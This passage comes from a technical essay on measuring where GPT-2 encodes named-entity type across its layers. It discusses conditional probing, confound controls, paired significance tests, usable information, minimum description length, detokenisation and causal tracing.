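Subtracting a baseline score can also mislead, because two layers may classify different names correctly. A late layer might lose some cues from the word itself but gain information from context. Its score could then equal layer 0's, giving a difference of zero even though GPT-2 has added useful information.

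Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this by giving the probe both sets of vectors at once:

$$\text{gain}^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Perf}\big([h^{(0)}; h^{(\ell)}]\big) - \mathrm{Perf}\big([h^{(0)}; \mathbf{0}]\big)$$

Perf is the probe's score, the semicolon joins two vectors into a longer one, and **0** is a vector of zeros that replaces the missing layer. A layer's result now reflects whatever the layer adds and isn't lowered by what it has lost since layer 0.

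One study used linear probes on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, to measure what each layer adds beyond layer 0. For parts of speech, the ordinary curve fell in the later layers, but this conditional curve stayed high for many more layers. Most of the apparent decline was therefore a loss of information that layer 0 could supply. For named entities, conditioning on layer 0 did not change the trend. This is mildly reassuring for the type curve, but GPT-2 might behave differently because it can use only the words before a name, while RoBERTa can use words on both sides.

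### Capital letters, frequency and topic

Entity type also correlates with other properties of names and the texts they appear in. Acronyms in capitals are often organisations, famous cities appear in text more often than most surnames, and sports reports contain many team names. A probe can use any of these cues, and its accuracy doesn't show which ones it used.

Spelling and frequency are properties of the tokens, so a probe may be able to read them from layer 0, and they should mostly raise the start of the accuracy curve. Topic is more worrying because information about it reaches the name through attention to earlier words. As blocks add more of this information, accuracy could rise with depth even if GPT-2 did nothing specific to that name's type.

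The simplest control is to train a classifier on the cues alone. If capital letters, name length and word frequency give 60% accuracy, they could account for that much of the probe's accuracy. The researcher can also remove a cue. The film-related queries that Epure and Hennequin used were all in lower case, and GPT-2 still reached an F1 of 0.80 for persons and 0.60 for creative works. GPT-2 can therefore do this task without capital letters, though having only two types made it fairly easy.

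To control for topic, the researcher can train the probe on some subjects and test it on others, for example by leaving all sports reports out of training. This is a hard test. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, predictions from every set of vectors were less accurate than using the average of the missing coordinates for every place. If the type curve still rises on unfamiliar subjects, topic can't be the main cause.

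Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, propose a method that handles several cues together by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden state from a list of known features, using ridge regression. They measure the share of the hidden states' variance that it fails to explain, then remove one group of features, fit the probe again and see how much this share grows. For entity type, the quantity of interest would be

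$$\Delta_{\text{type}} = \mathrm{UV}(\text{all features except type}) - \mathrm{UV}(\text{all features}), \qquad \mathrm{UV} = 1 - R^2$$

Δ is close to zero if capital letters, frequency and topic already explain everything in the hidden states that type explains, so a clearly positive Δ means that type explains something those cues don't.

Shen and colleagues applied this to BERT with two groups of features, static word vectors and grammatical properties. Removing the word vectors worsened the prediction more at every layer, but removing the grammatical properties also worsened it, so grammar contributed something beyond the words themselves.

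They also found that a probe can read a property from the hidden states even when that property explains almost none of their variance. In a speech model that they had trained further to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the top layers with some accuracy, but the encoding probe showed that speech sounds explained hardly any of the variance in those layers.

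An encoding sweep of GPT-2 would produce a second curve, which could differ in shape from the accuracy curve. Type might stay easy to read in the late layers while explaining a shrinking share of the hidden state, because later blocks add other information. Shen and colleagues didn't test GPT-2 or entity types. Their method controls only for the cues on the list, and a group with many detailed features can look more important than a group with few. In GPT-2, the outlier coordinates could also dominate the variance unless the researcher standardises the hidden states first.

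### Differences due to chance

With 2,000 test names and an accuracy of 93%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{2000}} \approx 0.0057$$

or 0.57 points. If we treat the scores of two layers as independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times larger, about 0.81 points. The layers must then differ by 1.96 times that, or about 1.6 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level. Many of the differences on a plateau are smaller.

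The scores are not really independent, since both probes face the same names. Some names are easy at every layer and some are hard at every layer, and neither kind helps to decide which layer is better. A paired test ignores them and looks only at names that one layer gets right and the other gets wrong. In an invented example, layer 6 gets 1,860 names right and layer 9 gets 1,840:

| | Layer 9 right | Layer 9 wrong |
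|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 right | 1,810 | 50 |
| Layer 6 wrong | 30 | 110 |

The difference is one point, too small for the independent test. But the layers disagree on only 80 names, and layer 6 wins 50 of them. With *b* and *c* for the two kinds of disagreement and *n* for the number of names, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{80}}{2000} \approx 0.0045$$

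A difference of about 0.9 points is now enough. If the two layers' probes made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 278 names, and the threshold would rise back to 1.6 points. Paired tests are especially useful for neighbouring layers because the residual stream carries most of one layer's information into the next, so their probes tend to fail on the same names.

Both calculations assume that the test examples are independent. If the 2,000 examples are four mentions each of 500 names, and a probe gets all four mentions of a name right or all four wrong, they provide only as much evidence as 500 examples, and the standard error doubles to 1.14 points. Barenholtz dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole countries and centuries instead of single names. In a type sweep, the researcher can resample whole names or texts and compute the difference between two layers on each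 resample.

Comparing layer 6 with each of the other 12 layers also increases the risk of a false alarm, because each of the 12 tests could produce one. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 12, which gives about 0.4%. In the example, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 about 3% of the time, so layer 6's lead over layer 9 would no longer count as significant.

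Choosing the best layer by its test score also overstates that layer's accuracy. If all 13 layers had a true accuracy of 93% and independent errors, the highest of the 13 test scores would be about 94% on average. The actual bias is smaller because all the layers are tested on the same names. Barenholtz avoided it by setting aside a fifth of the training data, choosing the layer that scored best on that part, refitting the probe on all the training data and using the test set only once.

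Choosing a layer on validation data removes the bias from its reported score, but validation scores are noisy, so the selected layer can still vary on a plateau, as EMBER's did between datasets. Repeating the choice on many resamples of the validation names shows how stable it is. If layer 7 is selected 30% of the time and the other layers from 5 to 11 account for the rest, the result to report is a plateau from layer 5 to layer 11.

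## What "most type information" can mean

The claim that GPT-2's middle layers carry the most type information can refer to any of three quantities:

- the information about type that a layer's hidden states contain, whether or not a practical probe could extract it
- the information that a linear probe can use
- the information that a layer adds to what was available at the layer before

A layer sweep measures roughly what a linear probe can use, but its results are easily mistaken for one of the other quantities. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), for example, discusses probes that predict whether a statement is true and are most accurate on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B. It concludes that the early to middle layers extract this information, which is later either lost or no longer linearly separable. Accuracy alone can't show where the model extracted the information or whether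 any of it was lost.

### Information in Shannon's sense

Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about the type *T* of a randomly chosen name is its entropy, and the mutual information between *T* and a hidden state *h* is the amount by which knowing *h* reduces that uncertainty:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t), \qquad I(T;h) = H(T) - H(T \mid h)$$

H(T | h) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows *h* and has unlimited data and computing power.

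According to the data-processing inequality, a computation on some data *X* can't increase its mutual information with *T*, as long as the computation has no other source of information about *T*:

$$I(T; f(X)) \le I(T; X)$$

Take the text up to and including the last token of a name, at position *i*, and write $h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}$ for all its hidden states at layer ℓ. Block ℓ computes these from the same positions at the previous layer and from GPT-2's fixed weights, so

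$$I\big(T; h_{1:i}^{(0)}\big) \ge I\big(T; h_{1:i}^{(1)}\big) \ge \cdots \ge I\big(T; h_{1:i}^{(L)}\big)$$

The hidden states of the whole prefix therefore never gain information about type from one layer to the next, so layer 0 has at least as much as any later layer.

However, a probe normally receives the hidden state of only one token, and that state can gain information from earlier tokens through attention. Suppose "York" always appears at the same position, ending "New York" (a location) in half of the texts and "Duke of York" (a person) in the other half. At layer 0 the vector for "York" is identical in both cases, so it contains no information about which type is correct. Once attention has brought in the preceding words, the vector can contain one bit about the type, though the prefix as a whole contained that bit from the start.

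The MLP has no access to other positions, so by the inequality, $h_i^{(\ell)}$ can't have more information about type than $u_i^{(\ell)}$, the vector between the two sublayers.

In theory, a single token's hidden state reaches its maximum type information almost at once. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in models of this kind, different texts produce different hidden states at the last token, except at parameter settings that random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of reaching. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions. The proof needs only one attention head to carry information about an earlier token to the last one, so the result should already hold at layer 1.

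Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for exceptions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no two identical states at any layer of any model, including several sizes of GPT-2. Their algorithm reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error from the hidden states of all positions at one layer of GPT-2 small.

If each state identifies the whole prefix, an ideal observer can recover the text from it and judge the type as well as anyone could from that text. Shannon information about the type would then rise between layer 0 and layer 1 and stay exactly constant through layer 12, so no middle layer could have more of it than layer 1.

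The theorem also covers models with random weights, so an untrained GPT-2 would have the same flat curve. Yet Li, Cotterell and Sachan's linear probe did far better on the trained GPT-2 small than on a random one. Shannon information can't explain this gap, partly because it counts any difference between two vectors, however small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states at the first layer were only 0.001 apart.

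### The argument against probing for information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reached a similar conclusion about BERT. They started from the idea that the purpose of a probe is to estimate mutual information. A probe's average loss in bits can't be lower than H(T | h), apart from sampling error, so it gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;h) \ge H(T) - \mathcal{L}$$

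A more accurate probe gives a bound closer to the true value. They therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex, and rejected the usual preference for simple ones. They saw no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the answer.

They then argued that the true value is already known. If every sentence *S* gives a different set of vectors, BERT has an inverse, and applying the data-processing inequality in both directions gives

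$$I(T;S) \ge I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)\big) \ge I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S)$$

If information means mutual information, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence itself. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" therefore calls the search for syntax in those vectors "nonsensical".

I think the mathematics is right and is a good reason to reject the definition. Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how far the definition is from what probes measure. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of static embeddings, on parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT can't have less information than a static embedding of the same word. But even with the best of 50 probes in each case, BERT's estimated advantage was positive in only five languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. They attribute the negative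 results to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and suggest that future work should define how easy information is to extract.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that a good representation and a good probe are different things even in information theory. The loss of a probe splits into three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(T) - I(T;h) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p})$$

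The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average loss added because the probe's probabilities differ from the true probabilities *p*. A low loss can come from high mutual information or from a probe that fits well.

In this formula, H(T) is the same at every layer because the names are the same. If the mutual information is also the same from layer 1 onwards, every difference in loss between layers 1 and 12 comes from the KL term. The curve of loss across layers then shows how well a linear probe can fit each layer, not how much information the layer contains.

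Hewitt and colleagues accept the inequality but conclude that estimating mutual information is not the purpose of probing. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because the definition sets no limit on the work needed to decrypt it. The plain text is still far more useful, and a language model can likewise do useful work by making a property easier to read.

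### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. They limit the observer to a chosen family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, and ask how much a representation helps the best member of that family. For entity type and a hidden state,

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](T)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid h)$$

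Here *f*[*h*](*T*) is the probability that predictor *f* assigns to the correct type, and the infimum is the lowest average loss that the family can approach. The symbol ∅ means the predictor receives no hidden state. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. In a layer sweep, the family is the set of linear probes.

Suppose that four types are equally frequent. Without the hidden state, the best prediction is 25% for each, with a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the probe's loss on held-out names is 0.3 bits, then

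$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to T) \approx 2 - 0.3 = 1.7 \text{ bits}$$

A probe that always gave the correct type a probability of 81% would have a loss of 0.3 bits. Most software reports loss with natural logarithms, so the researcher has to divide by 0.693 to get bits. The starting uncertainty depends on the dataset, and is about 1.95 bits for the mix of types in the CoNLL-2003 training set.

Accuracy and usable information can rank layers differently. In a hypothetical example, probes at two layers each assign the correct type to 90% of names. The first probe gives the correct type a probability of 0.9 when it is right and 0.05 when it is wrong, which yields 1.43 bits of usable information. The second gives 0.6 and 0.2, which yields 1.10 bits. The layers tie on accuracy, but the first has more usable information because its probe is much more confident when it is right.

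Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point in reverse: a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information but little that is usable. The simplest case is an exclusive-or, where the label depends on whether two features differ. Paris, London, Nike and Shell at the corners of a square, in the earlier example, had this form. Here the features *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common:

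| *a* | *b* | Type | GELU(*a* − *b*) + GELU(*b* − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | location | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | location | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | organisation | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | organisation | 0.68 |

A linear probe computes a score $s(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$, and for any weights

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

A linear probe can't give both locations negative scores and both organisations positive ones, because the two locations' scores must have the same sum as the two organisations' scores. The linear probe with the lowest loss always gives each type a probability of 50%. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the hidden state, so the usable information is zero.

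If we ignore layer normalisation, GPT-2's MLP can solve this with two hidden units. One unit computes GELU(*a* − *b*), the other computes GELU(*b* − *a*), and the MLP writes their sum into the hidden state. A linear probe can then separate the types with a threshold between 0 and 0.68, so the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 while the Shannon information stays at 1 bit.

Under this definition, the middle layers could have the most type information, but only for a given family of probes. A nonlinear probe such as EMBER's could compute the exclusive-or itself, so a claim about the best layer should specify the kind of probe.

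The amount of training data also matters. Xu and colleagues derive a limit on the error of the estimate that typically halves when the data quadruple. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) includes the data in the definition, measuring the information that an observer with given prior beliefs can extract after seeing *N* labelled examples. With very few examples, probes trained on BERT's long vectors overfitted and predicted labels less well than guessing from label frequencies. As *N* grows, the measure approaches usable information for the same family of probes. Two sweeps of GPT-2 with 1,000 and 100,000 names could therefore rank the layers differently without either being wrong.

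### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because labels that it predicts confidently and correctly take few bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total number of bits must also account for the probe.

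In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Neither of them has a probe for the first block, so each of its $n_1$ labels costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where *K* is the number of types. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it for the next block, and retrain:

$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{B-1} \; \sum_{n \,\in\, \text{block } j+1} \log_2 \hat{p}^{(j)}_{y_n}(h_n)$$

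Here *B* is the number of blocks, and $\hat{p}^{(j)}$ comes from the probe trained on the first *j* of them. An invented comparison of two layers, with 1,200 names and four types, could look like this:

| Names | Layer 3, bits per name | Layer 8, bits per name |
|---|---|---|
| 1–75 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 76–150 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 151–300 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 301–600 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 601–1,200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total cost | 990 bits | 750 bits |

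The two probes perform equally well by the last block. The code is shorter at layer 8 because that layer's probe needed fewer examples to reach that level of performance.

Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. Weights that can vary without affecting the predictions need little precision and cost little, so a simple rule is cheap. They tested both codes on ELMo, with a nonlinear probe for the 18 OntoNotes types:

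| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (static word vectors) | 92.3% | 40 kilobits | 40 kilobits |
| 1 | 95.0% | 27 kilobits | 27 kilobits |
| 2 | 95.3% | 30 kilobits | 26 kilobits |
| 1, random weights | 93.5% | 34 kilobits | 35 kilobits |
| 2, random weights | 93.6% | 34 kilobits | 35 kilobits |

The random versions keep ELMo's trained word vectors. At layer 1, training the layers above those vectors improves accuracy by only 1.5 points, but the online code is about 30% longer without that training. Description length therefore shows the effect of training much more clearly than accuracy does.

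Code length shows less clearly which layer is best for entity type. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 for all tasks, but the online code for entities is a small exception. Their case is stronger for parts of speech, where accuracy favoured layer 1 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and layer 2 with another (97.38% against 97.48%), while the code was clearly shorter at layer 1 with every seed they tried.

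### What a layer adds to layer 0

Conditional probing, the method of giving a probe layer 0 and a later layer together, also has an interpretation in terms of usable information. If the score is the negative loss, the gain estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}\big(h^{(\ell)} \to T \mid h^{(0)}\big) = H_{\mathcal{V}}\big(T \mid h^{(0)}\big) - H_{\mathcal{V}}\big(T \mid h^{(0)}, h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Conditional probing measures what a linear probe can learn from layer ℓ that it could not learn from layer 0. Hewitt and colleagues applied it to ELMo as well as RoBERTa. For named entities in ELMo, subtracting the baseline gave 0.24 bits for layer 1 and 0.23 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.25 and 0.24. For parts of speech, conditional probing halved the gap between the two layers, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. RoBERTa showed the same contrast between named entities and parts of speech.

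*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds an upper limit to the baseline. The floor is the best possible score from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. No hidden state can exceed the ceiling, because of the data-processing inequality. A probe's result is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe covers. For entity type in GPT-2, the floor could be what the name alone predicts and the ceiling what the whole prefix predicts. With a floor of 80%, a ceiling of 96% and a probe accuracy of 92%, the share would be 12/16, or 75%.

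Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of simulated scientific studies. On a different kind of data, the probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share went from 78% to 82%. Judged by *R*² alone, the hidden states would wrongly seem to have become worse. The gain from conditional probing would have been misleading in the same way, since it roughly halved. In a sweep on one dataset, the floor and ceiling are the same at every layer, so using the share can't change the shape of the curve. It is more useful for comparing curves from different datasets.

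### Where type forms and where it is easiest to read

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that a property's place in a model could just as well be the layer where most of the information first becomes available. They therefore compare each layer with the one before it:

$$g_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}\big([h^{(\ell)}; h^{(\ell-1)}]\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad \text{share}_\ell = \frac{\max(0, g_\ell)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \max(0, g_k)}$$

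The probe for $g_\ell$ receives both layers, so a layer isn't penalized for discarding information that the previous layer had. A simpler version subtracts each layer's accuracy from the next layer's, which gives the slope of the ordinary accuracy curve. In their experiments, the two versions gave much the same results.

They trained probes with 64 hidden units on seven BERT models, each for a different language. One pair of tasks was to predict a word's part of speech, scored separately for words with their most frequent tag and for words with a less usual one. The other was to find a word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree and its grandparent, the parent's parent. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

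| Task | Most accurate layer | Layer of largest gain | Share of gain in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, usual tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Part of speech, less usual tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

The gap can be much wider in a single model. In German BERT, probes identified less usual tags most accurately at layer 11, but the largest gain came at layer 1. The details varied a lot between languages, and Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that the results are not robust. They did not test entity types or GPT-2.

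A made-up accuracy curve for entity type in GPT-2 small shows how the same thing could happen there:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 92.3 |
| Gain (points) | – | 12.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

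The best layer is 9, but block 9 contributes only 0.2 of the 22.9 points gained between layers 0 and 9. Block 1 contributes 12 points, more than half, and blocks 1 to 3 together contribute 83%. The middle third, layers 4 to 8, has high accuracy but adds only 16% of the gain. Layer 9 or one of its neighbours is therefore the best choice for reading types from GPT-2, while the first few blocks are the place to start when studying how GPT-2 computes them. The expected layer also depends on where the curve rises, so it would be low here.

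Noise on a plateau distorts shares of the gain, because the formula counts random increases but ignores random decreases. Suppose accuracy truly rises by 20 points over the first three layers and stays flat over the other nine, and each measured accuracy has an independent error of about half a point. The flat layers will then appear to add about 2.5 points in total, and the first three layers' share will fall from 100% to about 89%.

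A gain at one layer can also have two causes. Attention may have brought in information that the token's state lacked, or the block may have put existing information into a form that a linear probe can use. A probe on $u_i^{(\ell)}$, the vector between the two sublayers, would help to distinguish these causes, since any further gain from the MLP must be a change of form, while a gain from attention could be either.

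## How the early layers make type readable

GPT-2's early layers change a name's hidden state in ways that should make its type easier to read. Attention brings in information from the name's other tokens and from the words before it. The MLPs add facts that GPT-2 learned about the entity in training. Researchers have studied these processes in GPT-2 and similar models, but they almost always measured something other than entity type, so the link to the type curve is mostly inferred.

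### Names of a single token

"Jackson" is a single token, so its embedding already covers the whole name. Training shaped that embedding through every context where the token appeared, so it should reflect that Jackson is usually a surname. The embedding is the same when the text is about Jackson, the capital of Mississippi.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues measured how much GPT-2 XL's vectors reveal about an entity. They used 1,209 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). For each vector, they applied the step that GPT-2 uses to turn its final hidden state into a prediction, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Their measure, the attributes rate, is the share of those 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity, leaving out common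 words.

The best-scoring token embedding in each name had an attributes rate of 19.3% on average, while the hidden state at the name's last token reached close to 50% in the upper layers. The embeddings therefore contain some information about the entity, but much less than the upper-layer hidden states do.

If the text around a single-token name gives no clues, attention can add little. GPT-2 can still rework the embedding and add stored facts, and much of this may happen in block 1. Zhang and Nanda (2023) note in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the first MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output regardless of the task. Geva and colleagues also found a large change over the first block, but in the vectors for the words around the name. When they gave later attention sublayers only the layer 0 vectors for those words, at least one sublayer still singled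 out the model's answer for about 5% of prompts. With layer 1 vectors, this rose to 59%.

A type curve for single-token names shown alone should therefore start high, rise mostly in the first block or two, and then flatten. Nobody appears to have plotted this curve for GPT-2. A fair comparison with longer names would have to match the two groups for frequency, because single-token names tend to be more common.

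### Joining the pieces of a name

The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". At layer 0, a probe on the last token gets information only from "nea". Detokenisation is the process of combining such pieces into a representation of the whole word or name.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, showed that part of this process is visible in GPT-2 small's weights, without running the model on any text. They looked at the attention scores in block 1, where the input at position *i* is just a token embedding *e* plus a position vector *p*, divided by its standard deviation σ:

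$$x_i = \frac{e_i + p_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad s_{ij} = x_i W x_j^\top + b\,x_j^\top$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is one head's score from token *i* to an earlier token *j*, before the softmax. *W* and *b* combine the head's query and key weights with the learned parts of the layer normalisation. Multiplying out gives six terms. One depends only on which two tokens are involved:

$$T^{ee}_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

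For any current token, this term ranks all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as possible attention targets. With "iens" as the current token, head 7 (counting from 0) ranks " sap" first and "Al" second, which would form "sapiens" and "Aliens". With " Jackson", the top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

Kamoda and colleagues then checked whether the heads give high scores to pairs of tokens that often occur next to each other in web text. On their measure, a head whose scores are unrelated to these pairs gets 0.5 and a perfect head gets 1. Head 7 got 0.88 and two other heads got about 0.8. Head 1 got 0.40, because it mostly attends to copies of the current token.

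Two more of the six terms depend only on position, and together they favour nearby tokens. The first block can therefore attend to a token that is both nearby and likely to belong to the same name. This analysis covers only where attention goes in that block. Kamoda and colleagues also do not explain how GPT-2 avoids merging single-token words with their neighbours.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found what may be a later stage of the same process. They trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy fell rapidly in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens, including the earlier tokens of the same name.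 Words made of several tokens showed the same drop at their last token.

Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. The result covers only what a linear probe can read, so other methods may still recover the pieces. If GPT-2 also makes this replacement, that would help explain how type can become easier to read while the exact word becomes harder. But the study tested only Llama models, and only on entities the models had probably learned.

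As a model reads "New York Film Festival", the likely entity type changes from a city to an event. Popovič and Färber ran EMBER on a sentence about a film that "premiered at the 57th New York Film Festival", and the system correctly predicted an event at "Festival". A layer-by-layer sweep at "York" would show a city becoming easier to recognise. At "Festival", the event would probably be easy to recognise from the first layers, because the word already suggests one.

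EMBER's scores suggest that such changes within a name are common. When Popovič and Färber let every token keep its own predicted label, GPT-2 XL's F1 on the full task was 71.1% on CoNLL-2003 and 64.4% on OntoNotes. Copying labels backwards between tokens that seemed to belong together raised the scores to 87.3% and 72.0%, though part of the gain comes from correcting tokens that the probe had wrongly placed outside any name.

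If joining a name's tokens causes the early rise, the rise should be larger for multi-token names than for single-token ones. Among multi-token names, it should be largest when the last token says little about the entity type, as with "nea", and smallest when it makes the type clear, as with "Festival". These predictions are also untested for entity types in GPT-2.

### Ambiguous names and the words before them

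Joining the pieces doesn't settle whether Jackson is a person or a city. For that, attention has to bring in clues from outside the name. The sentence about the festival also contains an example of this. It begins 'The movie "The Irishman"', and EMBER's type probe labelled the title a work of art, although the phrase by itself could describe a person. (EMBER then discarded the label because its other probe had failed to detect the boundaries of the name.)

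The same probe mislabelled "Harry Potter" in "Harry Potter is a book title", where the deciding words come after the name, but not in "The book is titled Harry Potter". Popovič and Färber ran the two sentences as one text, so at the second mention GPT-2 could use the whole first sentence as well as "The book is titled". The example therefore doesn't show which clue made the difference. It also comes from a single layer, so it provides no evidence about the effect of depth.

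Names like the first "Harry Potter" limit accuracy at every layer and could even make it fall in later layers. If each block of GPT-2 adds more information about the boy wizard to the hidden state, the probe should assign a higher probability to "person", and some mentions that it classified correctly by luck at layer 0 would become errors. In Popovič and Färber's experiments, decisive words after the name had a limited effect on overall performance, so any such drop should be small on ordinary text.

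When a name is ambiguous but the words before it indicate its type, accuracy should start low and rise later than it does for unambiguous names. Pairs such as "She flew to Jackson" and "She spoke to Jackson" would test this cleanly. The name's layer 0 vector is identical in both, so a probe choosing between person and location can beat 50% only with information from "flew" and "spoke".

Such a sweep could also show how a clue's distance from the name affects when it arrives. Block 1 attends more to nearby tokens, which suggests that a clue next to the name could reach it almost immediately, while a clue at the start of a long sentence might arrive some blocks later. Words such as "flew" may need little processing before they are useful as clues, since the surrounding words became much more useful after one block in Geva and colleagues' experiment.

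No such test of entity type in GPT-2 seems to exist. The closest result is from Sakata and colleagues, who found that Llama-2 7B separates entities with the same name in its early layers. However, they repeated the sentences in the input, so the model also had access to the words after the name.

### Facts from the MLPs

Context is of little help in "They talked about Mennea". GPT-2 can still classify the name if it learned in training that Mennea was an athlete. The main evidence on how such facts enter the hidden state comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who studied GPT-2 XL with a method called causal tracing. It involves three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct answer is Seattle:

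- In the clean run, the researcher saves all the hidden states.
- In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually ruins the answer.
- In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one saved hidden state back in its place and lets the model continue from there.

If *P* is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, the two quantities of interest are

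$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h_i^{(\ell)} = P_{*,\,\text{restored } h_i^{(\ell)}} - P_*$$

Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows, the noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring states at the last token of the name recovered part of this loss:

| Restored at the last token of the name | Largest average gain in probability |
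|---|---|
| one hidden state | 8.7 points |
| ten consecutive MLP outputs | 6.6 points |
| ten consecutive attention outputs | 1.6 points |

Restoring a single hidden state had the largest effect at layer 16 of 48, a third of the way through the model. Meng and colleagues call this layer 15 because they count blocks from 0. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so the useful information seems to build up over several blocks.

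In a further test, they restored an early hidden state but froze the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the state at the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring it at higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention in the same way made no such difference. This is good evidence that the MLPs in between do necessary processing on the name's early representation.

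However, the peak at layer 16 doesn't mark the point where GPT-2 recalls the fact. If the name is a single token, restoring its clean state at layer 0 removes all the noise and brings back the full answer before GPT-2 has recalled any fact. With a longer name, restoring the last token at layer 0 leaves the other tokens corrupted, while a later clean state of the last token already includes information from them. Part of the increase up to layer 16 must therefore come from combining the name's tokens.

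The last token isn't always the most important one in a name. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the fact about the company's location depended on "Mitsubishi", and for "Windows Media Player", the maker's name depended on "Windows". For the French aristocrat Madame de Montesson, the important word was "Madame", which is also an obvious clue that she is a person. A probe at the last token can use such clues only after attention has moved them there.

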